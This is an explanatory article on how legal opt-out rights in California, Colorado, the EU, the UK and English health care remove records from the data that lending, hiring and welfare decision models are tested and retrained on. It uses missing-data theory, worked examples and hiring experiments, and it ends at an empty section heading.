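# How opt-out rights change the data that decision models learn from and are tested on

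## Decision models, opt-outs and missing records

A decision model is a statistical or machine-learning system whose output determines, or largely determines, a decision about a person, such as whether they get a loan or a job interview. An opt-out is a person's refusal to have such a model decide about them, to have their data used, or both. Institutions build and test these models on records of past cases, then rebuild them from newer records. Each opt-out can remove information from those records, and the people who opt out may differ from those who don't.

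Decision models are already common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that put more than 60% of the US population in places where judges see a computed risk score before deciding on pretrial release. Lenders such as Upstart predict whether applicants can repay, and hospitals, schools and welfare offices also use models. A broad legal right to opt out of them is newer. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as a similar Colorado law (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The California rules cover tools that replace human judgement in areas like lending, housing, jobs and health care, according to StateScoop. A business must tell people how it will decide if they opt out, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*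 gives purely human review as an example. A business may sometimes offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out, according to the National Law Review.

### How a deployed model works

A lender, for example, turns an applicant's form and credit report into a row of features, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. The model converts the row into a score, typically an estimate of the chance that someone with those features will default, and a threshold converts the score into a decision. If X stands for the features and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for default and Y = 0 for repayment, the ideal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x who default. The model flags an applicant when r(x) exceeds a threshold t. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that t = 1/2 is the best threshold when both kinds of mistake cost the same,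 because it gives the fewest mistakes. A lender that loses more on a default than on turning away a good customer will set t lower.

The outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label, comes months or years later. The lender compares outcomes with the model's earlier predictions to test the model, then adds the new cases to its files and retrains the model on them. The same textbook's *Introduction* shows the process as a loop that runs from measurement to model to action and, through feedback, back to the data. The standard theory of learning from examples assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a single fixed population, the one the model will serve, but an opt-out changes which people are included in the examples.

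The model errs when its flag doesn't match the outcome, and we can count these errors in several ways. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants would default and the other 900 would repay. The model flags 125 people, 80 of whom would default. It wrongly flags 45 people (false positives) and wrongly passes 20 (false negatives).

| Measure | Definition | In this batch |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong predictions as a share of everyone | 65 of 1,000, or 6.5% |
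| False positive rate | Flagged people as a share of those who would repay | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| False negative rate | Unflagged people as a share of those who would default | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Precision | Those who would default as a share of flagged people | 80 of 125, or 64% |

These measures have different denominators, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. A model that never flagged anybody would have an error rate of only 10% here but would be useless. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, had the same problem in practice. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

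Averages can also hide poor results for some groups. *Introduction* notes that an overall error rate of 5% is compatible with terrible performance on a minority group. Fairness audits therefore compare selection rates or error rates between groups.

### Two points at which a record disappears

The first loss occurs when a person opts out, because a human then decides the case and the model never scores it. The eligible population is everyone the model could have scored, and the remaining population is those who did not opt out. Depending on the right, the lender may keep the application form of someone who opted out and may learn whether they repaid, but its ordinary test of the model covers only the remaining population.

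The second loss comes after the decision. An applicant whom the lender turns down has no loan to repay, so nobody finds out whether the model was right. This is known as the selective labels problem in research on lending and bail. If the lender declines everyone the model flags, it cannot observe false positives or count the defaults it avoided, so it can compute none of the four measures in the table. It knows only the default rate among the people it approved.

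Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out what happens to error rates when past decisions remove whole rows from the data. Let Ŷ be the model's prediction, Y the actual outcome, Z the person's group, and D = 1 if the row remains in the data. The analyst wants P(Ŷ | Y, Z), the rates of right and wrong predictions in each group, but can only measure P(Ŷ | Y, Z, D = 1). The two are equal if, among people with the same outcome and group, the prediction is unrelated to whether the row remains. In lending they are usually related, because the old decision and the new prediction draw on the same features. Collecting more rows of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

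In one experiment, an algorithm designed to equalise false negative rates between groups was trained on incomplete data from COMPAS, a data set of US criminal defendants. The groups' rates differed by about half a percentage point on the training data but by about ten points on the test data. The records were missing because of past decisions, not opt-outs, so the evidence applies to opt-outs only by analogy. The same algebra applies, however, if D = 1 means "did not opt out".

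Their comparison of automated and human decisions also applies to opt-outs. If an algorithm made the past decisions using only recorded features, an analyst can generally still learn from the surviving rows how likely applicants with given features are to default. The analyst cannot do this if a human relied partly on an unrecorded factor that directly affects the outcome. An opt-out looks more like the human case, because the applicant makes the choice for reasons the lender mostly does not have on file.

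### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians usually divide missing data into three kinds, a division that grew out of Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), the popular practice before then was to assume that gaps in data arose totally at random. Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that produces the gaps, and gave the weakest general conditions under which doing so always leads to correct inferences. His paper did not use the phrase "missing completely at random", as Seaman, Galati and colleagues point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013). Below, R = 1 means that a person's record remains and R = 0 means that it is missing.

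Records are missing completely at random when everybody has the same chance of dropping out, whatever their features and outcome: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). The standard example, in van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, is a weighing scale with a dead battery. The opt-out equivalent would be a badly placed box on the application form that good and bad risks tick by accident equally often. The remaining population is then a random subset of the eligible one, so the lender loses only sample size. Real opt-outs will seldom be random in this way, because people usually refuse for a reason.

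The next kind is called "missing at random", although the missing and observed values may differ systematically. Other recorded variables must entirely account for the difference, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* Formally, P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Suppose applicants over 60 opt out three times as often as younger ones, but among people of the same age, those who leave are no different from those who stay. An analyst can then correct for the opt-outs by giving extra weight to the older applicants who stayed. This works only if the lender still knows how many older applicants left, and an opt-out that erases the whole record may also erase that information.

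All other data are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of dropping out depends on things outside the records, possibly including the missing value itself. For example, applicants whose credit files contain a namesake's debts may know about the mix-up when the lender does not, and ask for a human to decide because they expect the model to misjudge them. The data then lose cases the model would have got wrong, and the remaining records make the model look better than it is. Reweighting by age or income will not correct this. Van Buuren suggests looking for more data on why people left, or trying various assumptions to see how much the results change.

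The lender cannot tell from its own records whether its opt-outs are missing at random. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* describes Rubin's condition as untestable, so any argument that the condition holds has to rest on knowledge of why people opt out.

Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make that reasoning more exact in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. They explain that data are missing at random only relative to a particular set of variables. If the lender in the age example deletes age from its files, and age also predicts default, the opt-outs are no longer missing at random, even though applicants behave the same way. They advise drawing a diagram of what causes what, including what causes the gaps, and checking whether any path still connects a value to whether it is missing once the analysis accounts for the recorded variables.

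Recording more variables and adjusting for them can add bias. Suppose distrust of banks leads people both to opt out and to see a debt counsellor, while money trouble leads both to counselling and to default. Distrust and money trouble are unrelated in the whole population, but among people who saw a counsellor, those who do not distrust banks are more likely to have gone because of money trouble. Adjusting for counselling therefore creates a link between opting out and default that was not there before. Mathur and colleagues found a likely case of this in a Stockholm health survey, where including income in the adjustment moved the estimated effects towards zero.

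Definitions of "missing at random" differ. Rubin's original condition concerned only the gaps that occurred in the data at hand, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues recount an exchange of letters in which the statistician Heitjan called a data set with no gaps missing at random and Diggle disagreed, because they were using different definitions. A lender that wants a method to give the right answer across many batches of applicants needs the later, stronger definition.

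### A lender with 1,000 opt-outs

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. The lender lets applicants choose a loan officer's decision over the model's, and 300 people in A and 700 in B do so. Assume for now that the lender learns the outcome of everyone who remains, as it would if it lent to all 9,000 for a trial period and recorded the model's decisions without acting on them. This removes the problem of selective labels, so that only the effect of the opt-outs remains.

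| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible population | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Opted out of the model | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Remaining population | 5,700 | 3,300 | 9,000 |
| Model's errors on the remaining population | 570 (10%) | 330 (10%) | 900 (10%) |
| Errors it would have made on the opt-outs (the lender cannot see these) | 30 (10%) | 270 (39%) | 300 (30%) |
| Errors it would have made on the eligible population (the lender cannot see these) | 600 (10%) | 600 (15%) | 1,200 (12%) |

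The lender measures a 10% error rate in each group, which is correct for the people the model scored. In group A it is also correct for everyone eligible, because the model would also have misjudged 10% of the 300 who opted out. In group B, the model would have misjudged 600 of all 4,000 applicants, or 15%. Of those 600, 270 (45%) opted out, compared with 430 (about 13%) of the 3,400 it would have judged correctly. So if the lender records only group membership, B's opt-outs are missing not at random. They might still be missing at random given a fuller file, if something in it, such as a very short credit history, explained the whole difference.

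Whether losing these 1,000 people matters depends on how the lender uses the data. If it only wants to know how the model is doing on the applicants it still scores, no relevant record is missing. If it is thinking of selling the model to a bank that has similar applicants but offers no opt-out, the right forecast of the error rate is 12%, not 10%. A fairness audit of the 9,000 shows no difference between the groups, while an audit of all 10,000 would show a difference of five percentage points. If the lender retrains the model, the next version may have to learn about group B without 700 of its members, including many of those the current version gets wrong. The lender has to judge all this without the last two rows of the table. It can at best work out the lowest and highest values they could take, and it has to decide which population its error rate is supposed to describe.

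## What each opt-out right removes from the records

How much the lender can still learn about its 1,000 opt-outs depends on what they refused. If an applicant asked for a loan officer to decide, the lender still has the application form and may later see the applicant repay a loan. If an applicant had their file erased, the lender has nothing to study. A complete record contains the features, the score, the decision and the outcome. For each opt-out right, an analyst has to check which of these the lender still holds and whether it may use them, since it can keep a record for years without having permission to test or retrain a model on it.

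Testing a model requires its score and the outcome. Retraining it requires the features and the outcome, but not the old score. If an opt-out removes only the score, the person's record can still be used for retraining but not for testing.

### Five patterns

| What the person does | Features | Score | Decision | Outcome | Use in testing | Use in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the automated decision only | Kept | None | A human's | Seen if the human approves | No, unless the lender may score the person later | Usually yes |
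| Refuses data use only | Kept for the case itself | Kept for the case itself | The model's | Seen if the model approves | No, if the refusal covers testing | No |
| Has the record erased afterwards | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | No | No, though existing models stay as they are |
| Withholds single fields | Kept, with gaps | Made from fewer fields | The model's | Seen if the model approves | Yes, but perhaps not by group | Yes, with gaps |
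| Appeals against the model's decision | Kept, often with additions | Kept | The model's, then a reviewer's | Seen if the final decision is an approval | Yes | Yes |

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants opt out of scoring by a model. Loan officers approve 600 of them, and 60 of those borrowers default. The lender can calculate the borrowers' default rate, 10%, but it has no scores for them because the model never ran. It can't tell which borrowers the model would have flagged, so it can't include any of them in the model's error rate. The 400 rejected applicants have neither a score nor an outcome.

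The obvious fix is to run the 600 stored forms through the model now. The lender can do this only if it kept the features as they stood on the day of the application and the model version used then, and the law may forbid it to score people who asked not to be scored. Even then, the results would not be fully comparable, because a loan officer may have offered a smaller loan or asked for a guarantor, and some borrowers who would have defaulted on the original loan will repay the smaller one.

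Retraining is easier, because the 600 rows contain features and outcomes. But the officers chose which applicants would have an outcome, partly based on impressions they never wrote down. Goel and colleagues warned about this kind of human selection.

Now suppose that the same 1,000 people had refused only the use of their data. The lender's test would still show a 10% error rate, but the model would be deciding all 10,000 cases and getting 12% of them wrong. When people refuse the decision, the test at least describes the population that the model serves. That isn't true when they refuse only data use, because the model still decides their cases and its mistakes still affect them.

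Erasure removes a person's record from the next test or retraining of a model. A lender that tests its model every quarter may already have counted the person in an earlier error rate, and deleting the record doesn't change a model already fitted to it. The lender can reduce the effect of the loss by keeping a count of the people erased from each age band or region, which is too coarse to identify anyone but detailed enough for reweighting.

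Withholding a single field distorts the measured overall error rate less than removing the whole record, because the person stays in the test. However, the missing value may make the model's score for that person less accurate. If the missing field is ethnicity, the lender can't assign the person to an ethnic group, so a fairness audit can't include them when it compares groups.

An appeal can add information. If the model flags an applicant, a reviewer overturns the decision and the applicant repays, the lender has found a false positive, which it normally can't see. But applicants who appeal and win had the time to appeal and a case that persuaded the reviewer, so their repayment rate is a poor guide to whether the others the model flagged would repay.

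### California's right to refuse the decision

California's new rules mostly regulate automated decisions and leave the data largely untouched. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote them under the state's Consumer Privacy Act. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*.

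The rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology", which CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The decision must also be significant, meaning it provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care. Advertising doesn't count. The agency's original proposal also listed criminal justice, insurance, and essential goods and services, but the agency dropped them to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement, according to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Bail scores would be outside the right either way, because the rules bind businesses and not government bodies.

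California's opt-out covers less lending than the definition suggests. The Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already governs, including much of what banks and consumer lenders hold about their customers. The opt-out may therefore not apply to an ordinary bank loan applicant's file. The example of the lender with 1,000 opt-outs is best read as an illustration of the data problem, not a forecast for Californian banks.

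Where the right does apply, what it removes depends on when the person opts out. If the request arrives before the model has run, the business must not run it on that person's information. If it arrives later, the business must stop as soon as feasible, within 15 business days, and tell its service providers to do the same. The provision doesn't require the business to delete scores it has already produced. So someone who opts out before applying for credit leaves no score. If a model reviews credit limits every month and a borrower opts out in June, the borrower leaves scores only up to June. The business must generally wait at least 12 months before asking the person to consent to the model again.

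A business can't require more information than it needs to carry out an opt-out request, so it can't insist on a reason. Analysts would most like to know that reason, because the records alone can't show whether the data of people who opted out are missing at random. The business may let people refuse some uses and allow others, as long as it also offers a single option to refuse all of them. Someone who dislikes one model may choose that option and disappear from the records of several.

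### Exceptions and retraining in California

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the model's output and must consider whatever the person submits in support of the appeal. Two businesses with the same model could therefore end up with quite different data. A business that offers the opt-out has no score for anybody who opted out in time, while one that offers an appeal has a score for everybody and also learns a little about the model's false positives. Businesses have a reason to prefer the appeal, because it lets them keep using the model for every first decision. Nobody yet knows how many will choose it, because the duties haven't begun.

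Under another exception, employers and schools needn't offer an opt-out from a model they use solely to assess how well someone would perform at work or on a course when deciding whom to hire or admit. The exception applies only if the model works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers models used only to allocate work or set pay. An employer that relies on the hiring exception has a reason to run a fairness audit, which New York City already requires for hiring tools. The audit can include every applicant the model scored, because none of them could opt out.

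The right also does not cover the use of people's data to train these systems. An earlier draft would have let people opt out of that use, but the agency removed that right in 2025, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend noted at the time. A business must now complete a risk assessment before it processes personal information that it intends to use to train a model for significant decisions. It must weigh the privacy risks against the benefits and record how long it plans to keep each category of data, or how it will decide. That document would be a good starting point for an auditor because it should show how long the business keeps features and outcomes.

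A general rule limiting the purposes for which businesses can use personal information may still restrict retraining. The use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, either for the purpose people would expect or for another disclosed purpose compatible with it. As an example of a weak link between purposes, the regulations describe using a customer's cloud storage files for research on an unrelated facial recognition service. Retraining a loan model on old loan applications is much closer to the purpose for which applicants gave their information. It is less clear whether people who refused to let that model decide their case would expect this use, and the opt-out provision doesn't settle the question.

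Californians who want their data out of the training set have to use other rights. The right to delete applies to personal information the business collected from the person. A lender might have to delete the application form but could keep a report it bought from a credit bureau, so the row would lose some features and keep others. The right to limit the use of sensitive information produces the single-field pattern. Sensitive information includes health, precise location, citizenship, union membership, and racial or ethnic origin, several of which a fairness audit would use to compare groups.

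### Tools that only advise

The California right applies only if the business uses the model's output without human involvement. Under the regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer who understands how to use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A trained loan officer who reads the file and sometimes overrules the model meets this test, unlike a clerk who accepts every recommendation.

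A lender whose officers meet the test does not have to let applicants opt out of the model. It can score all 10,000 applicants and keep their features and scores. Its records lack only the outcomes of applicants its officers decline, which were also missing before the opt-out law.

The agency chose this narrow scope deliberately. Its first proposal covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included many advisory tools. After public comments, the agency limited the rules to the higher-risk use without a human, which protects fewer people but also removes fewer records. It said it might revisit the definition.

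Colorado's new law has a wider scope. It applies to tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), so it could cover a score that a human weighs with other evidence. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which was due to start on 30 June 2026 but will now never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

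A law with a wider scope does not necessarily leave more scores missing. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the statute as focused on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. If a human reviews a decision after the model has made it, the score stays on file. Colorado's separate 2021 Privacy Act lets residents opt out of profiling for decisions of this kind, so the state has both a right that can prevent a score and a right to have the result reviewed.

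### The GDPR and its British version

In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 deals with the decision, Article 21 with data use and Article 17 with erasure.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank that can rely on the contract exception may therefore score every applicant and deal with complaints afterwards, which is the appeal pattern. If it relies on consent, it never scores the applicants who refuse.

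The EU's Court of Justice has read the word "solely" fairly broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A person's refusal would then apply to the agency's score, and could leave a gap in the files of every lender that buys it.

Article 21 lets people object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing that an organisation justifies by a public task or by its own legitimate interests. The organisation must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. A bank might rely on its contract with a customer to justify scoring them, and on its legitimate interests to justify retraining the model on their data. A successful objection to the retraining would then remove the customer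 from the training data, but the bank would still use the model to make decisions about them.

The need to give personal grounds also affects who opts out. People with an unusual financial history have more grounds to cite than people with an ordinary one, and their cases may well be harder for a model to predict. But the bank will have their reasons on file, whereas a Californian business can't demand reasons.

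Under Article 17, people can ask an organisation to erase their data when, for example, it no longer needs the data, they withdraw the consent it relied on, or they have successfully objected to the processing. The organisation can refuse if the law obliges it to keep the data, if it needs the data for legal claims, or if erasure would seriously impair scientific research or statistical work that has proper safeguards.

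These exceptions could skew a lender's records. A lender pursuing an unpaid debt has a good reason to keep the file, whereas a customer who repaid years ago has a stronger case for deletion. If many customers who repaid request deletion, defaults will make up too large a share of the remaining records, and a model retrained on them will tend to overestimate risk. The data would be missing not at random, because whether a customer repaid would affect whether their record survived.

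In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the proposal as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The records would likely change because more lenders could use the contract exception and more people would challenge a decision after the model had scored them.

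The proposal was not yet law in late 2026, so the existing Article 22 still applies. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text the member states were discussing appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. White's account of the October text covers AI training and cookies, among other things, but mentions no change to Article 22. The member states may well want to leave the article roughly as it is, though the final law could differ.

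The October text could have a larger effect on retraining. According to *AI*, an article by noyb, a privacy campaign group that opposes the change, the text would generally let companies process personal data "in the context of AI" on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. The text refers to the right to object under Article 21, but noyb doesn't consider this a real safeguard because the right would apply anyway. If noyb has read the text correctly, people would usually have to object individually to keep their records out of the training data. The data would then lack the people who knew about the right and took the trouble to use it, whereas requiring consent would leave out everyone who did nothing.

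The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These let organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Most people who apply for a loan or a job therefore have a right to challenge the model's decision after it has scored them, which should leave fewer gaps in test data than a right to refuse the score would.

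### Patients who refuse research and parents who refuse a score

England's national data opt-out, which the health service introduced in 2018, only covers the use of data. It lets patients stop their confidential information from being used for research and planning. Before an organisation releases data for either purpose, it checks patients' NHS numbers against the list of opt-outs and removes the whole record of anyone on it. The opt-out doesn't apply if the patient has agreed to join a particular study, if the law requires the disclosure, or if the data no longer identify anyone.

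The opt-out doesn't affect the patient's own care either. Doctors still see the full record, and a hospital can still run a sepsis-warning model on the patient. But a research team that builds such a model from confidential records may have to train and test it without the people who opted out, so the team's error rate would leave out some of the patients the model is later used on. The hospital may be better able to check the model's accuracy, because the opt-out's rules treat local audits of the quality of care as part of care. The hospital could compare the model's warnings with what happened to every patient, including those whose records the researchers never received.

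Hello Baby, a support programme for families with newborns in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, lets parents opt out of being scored. The county runs a model on records it already holds to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home in the first three years. It uses the score to decide which families to offer the most intensive help. If parents opt out, the county doesn't run the model on their family, though they can still ask for support. County agencies continue to keep their usual records, so if a court later places the child in foster care, the county will have that outcome in its child welfare files but no score to compare it with.

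Even if the county calculated the score later, the outcome would not reliably show whether the score was accurate. High scores lead to offers of help, which may prevent some removals, but a family that opted out gets no offer unless it asks. If children in those families entered foster care more often than children with similar scores whose parents had not opted out, the county couldn't tell from that difference alone whether the model had underestimated the risk or the families had missed help that would have worked.

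## Who opts out, and how they differ

California's right to refuse an automated decision has not taken effect, so nobody can yet compare the people who use it with the people who don't. The closest evidence comes from hiring and health care. In hiring, some applicants could ask for a human interviewer, and others dropped out when they learned that AI was involved. In health care, patients can withhold their records from researchers. Only the patients were using a formal opt-out, and it applied to the use of their data rather than to a decision about them.

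### Applicants who could ask for a human

The closest thing to a trial of a decision opt-out took place in the Philippines, where PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, was hiring customer service staff for large American and European companies between March and June 2025. The firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two (13,396 applications). Jabarian and Henkel (2025) analysed the results in *Voice AI in Firms*.

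Most applicants chose the AI, including 69% of the 3,420 walk-in applicants who stated a preference and 82% of the 9,659 who applied remotely. Overall, about 22% asked for a human, more than twice the opt-out rate of the imaginary lender with 10,000 applicants.

That figure partly reflects how the firm put the question. It asked everybody to choose, whereas a legal opt-out normally leaves the model in place unless the person objects. Applicants who didn't reply to the invitation got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Other applicants in the experiment had no choice, and about 5% of the AI's interviews with them ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. That gives a rough idea of how many people opt out when they have to object, though the share who would have preferred a human was probably higher, because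 it takes some nerve to object in the middle of a job interview.

People also had reasons to choose the AI that were unrelated to trust. It could interview them at any time, including straight after the invitation, while human recruiters had to schedule a time. Attitudes toward AI mattered a little. In a follow-up survey, 77% of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected a negative effect. That relationship was statistically significant only after Jabarian and Henkel added control variables, and only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it.

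Applicants sat a standardised test after the interview. Those who had chosen a human did better, scoring 3.37 out of 6 in language against 3.14, and 49.77 out of 100 in analysis against 47.54. If the firm had evaluated its AI only on the people who accepted it, the sample would have been slightly weaker than the full group. The difference is small because nearly four in five accepted. If both groups were equally likely to sit the test, those who accepted the AI scored on average only about 0.05 points lower in language than everyone who chose, and about half a point lower in analysis.

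Even this gap may not come entirely from choice. Applicants took the test after the interview, so talking to an AI could have changed how hard they tried or whether they took the test. Jabarian and Henkel therefore compared applicants who chose the AI with those the firm had assigned to it, and did the same for the human interviewers. People who chose the AI still scored lower than those assigned to it, and people who chose a human scored higher than those assigned to one. But three of these four differences were no longer significant after adding controls. Jabarian and Henkel's conclusion that weaker applicants tend to choose the AI is plausible, but the evidence is less strong than the raw test scores suggest.

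A larger limitation is that human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the applicants knew it. Someone who is happy for a voice agent to ask about their work experience may feel differently about a model that decides whether they get the job, so the experiment is a close analogy for opting out of a decision model rather than direct evidence about it.

In the abstract of their latest revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) still report that the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers but no longer mention the choice group. The figures on choice come from the August 2025 version.

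### What an employer can infer from the choice

Jabarian and another economist, Pëllumb Reshidi, used the same experiment to build a model of how applicants choose. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, they assume that applicants pick the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. The choice then reveals something applicants know about themselves that the employer doesn't. This kind of private knowledge makes opt-outs missing not at random.

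Who gains depends on whether the employer uses that information and whether applicants realise it.

| What the employer does | What applicants know | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the choice | Their choice does not count | Workers gain and the employer loses |
| Uses the choice | They are unaware of this | The employer and high-ability applicants gain, and low-ability applicants lose |
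| Uses the choice | They know | The employer and high-ability applicants gain slightly, and low-ability applicants are worse off than under random assignment |

An employer that ignores the choice is worse off because each applicant appears in the setting that makes them look best, and the employer takes the result at face value. It makes more hires, including more bad ones. An employer that takes the choice into account can correct for this, but weaker applicants then do worse than if they had no choice. In Jabarian and Reshidi's simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results.

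These gains and losses come from a model, not from observing employers that adopted each policy. They also depend on how strategic applicants are. If many picked the AI because it could call them that afternoon, the choice carries less information about their ability. Based on the test scores in the Philippines, an employer that used the choice would think slightly better of applicants who asked for a human, contrary to the usual fear that refusing an algorithm looks suspicious.

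The opposite inference could hold in another setting. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, cite research by Fumagalli and colleagues in which high performers tended to prefer algorithms because they seemed more meritocratic. Lower performers preferred human recruiters, whom they expected to give more weight to personal characteristics. An employer who based a rule on people's choices in one of these settings and applied it in the other would penalise the wrong people.

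### Jobseekers who leave altogether

If an employer offers no human alternative, an applicant who dislikes the AI can only withdraw. Withdrawing differs from opting out because no human takes over the case and the applicant gives up the chance of a job. Withdrawals are therefore weaker evidence about opt-outs, but they help show which applicants the mention of AI puts off.

*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among people told that AI had matched them with a job than among those told that a human had made the match or told nothing about how it was made.

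*Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023) appears to describe an earlier version of this experiment, with 4,534 students at one US university. The students received emails recommending short paid jobs. Employers had picked keywords and software had matched those keywords with LinkedIn profiles, so an email could truthfully credit either the employer or an algorithm. About 8.2% of students clicked on the link. Crediting AI reduced the click rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 28%, while crediting the employer made almost no difference compared with crediting nobody. The students apparently assumed a human was responsible unless told otherwise. If loan applicants assume the same, a lender's opt-out rate will depend heavily on how clearly it tells them that a model will decide.

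It is harder to say who was put off. Crediting AI reduced clicks by 4.8 points among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but the difference between them and the technical students was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that people with less technical training are more wary. Students in fields that suited the job were just as likely to lose interest as the others, so employers lost good matches too.

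Irlenbusch and colleagues could look more closely at the quality of the people who stayed out, because everyone in their online experiment wrote a short job application before deciding whether to apply. The 1,191 participants, recruited in the UK, made that decision under four arrangements: a human evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a human who had seen GPT-4o's score, and GPT-4o given a human's score. Applying paid £16 if the application ranked first out of four and nothing otherwise, while staying out paid a guaranteed £4. Applying therefore paid more on average only for people with more than a one in four chance of coming first.

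When GPT-4o replaced the human evaluator, the share who applied fell from 33.1% to 30.0% among men and from 33.4% to 28.8% among women. When a human made the final evaluation with GPT-4o's advice, men's application rate was almost unchanged and women's fell to 31.0%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. When GPT-4o made the final evaluation after seeing a human's score, women's rate was 29.8%, still significantly below the rate with a human alone.

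The evaluators scored everyone, including people who decided not to apply. Employers and lenders almost never have scores for people who don't apply. The deterrent effect came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier arithmetic game, while competitive men kept applying regardless of who evaluated them. Women in the less competitive group received the highest AI scores of any subgroup, yet only 19% of them applied when GPT-4o was the sole evaluator. An employer that looked only at its applicants would have missed many of the people its own system rated highest.

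However, the stakes were a few pounds, and people who stayed out were guaranteed a payment. Some of them may have stayed out because AI made the gamble feel riskier. A loan applicant who moves from a model to a loan officer doesn't face the same trade-off, because they can still get the loan.

A field experiment with real jobs suggests that people can also blame AI for other features of a process. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications, and then randomly varied the next step.

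| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Confirm interest by clicking a link | 85% |
| Live online interview with a human | 68% |
| Recorded interview, answering questions alone | 40% |

Some applicants in the recorded interviews learned that AI would assess their answers, and others learned that the hiring team would. Completion was only three percentage points lower with AI assessment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the drop in completion came from having to record answers with nobody on the other end. In a separate experiment, Avery and colleagues found that people thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected more competition, since an employer can invite any number of people to record themselves.

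In Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme, a family can turn down a home visit without refusing the risk score, so enrolment figures for the support services don't measure the opt-out rate. A family's reasons for not wanting a visitor may also have little to do with the model.

Avery and colleagues also found that well-qualified people left in large numbers. Among applicants with a college degree, 87% continued when they only had to confirm their interest and 41% completed a recorded interview, almost the same drop as in the whole sample. Men and women were equally likely to continue without an interview, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded one. The researchers found no similar pattern by race.

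Gender differences can also reverse. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite an experiment by Avery and others in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for technology jobs, largely because women expected AI to be more objective than a human. In another study they cite, women's preference for algorithms grew when the human alternative was a man. So who opts out may depend on what people think of both the model and the human who would take over.

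### Patients who refuse the use of their records

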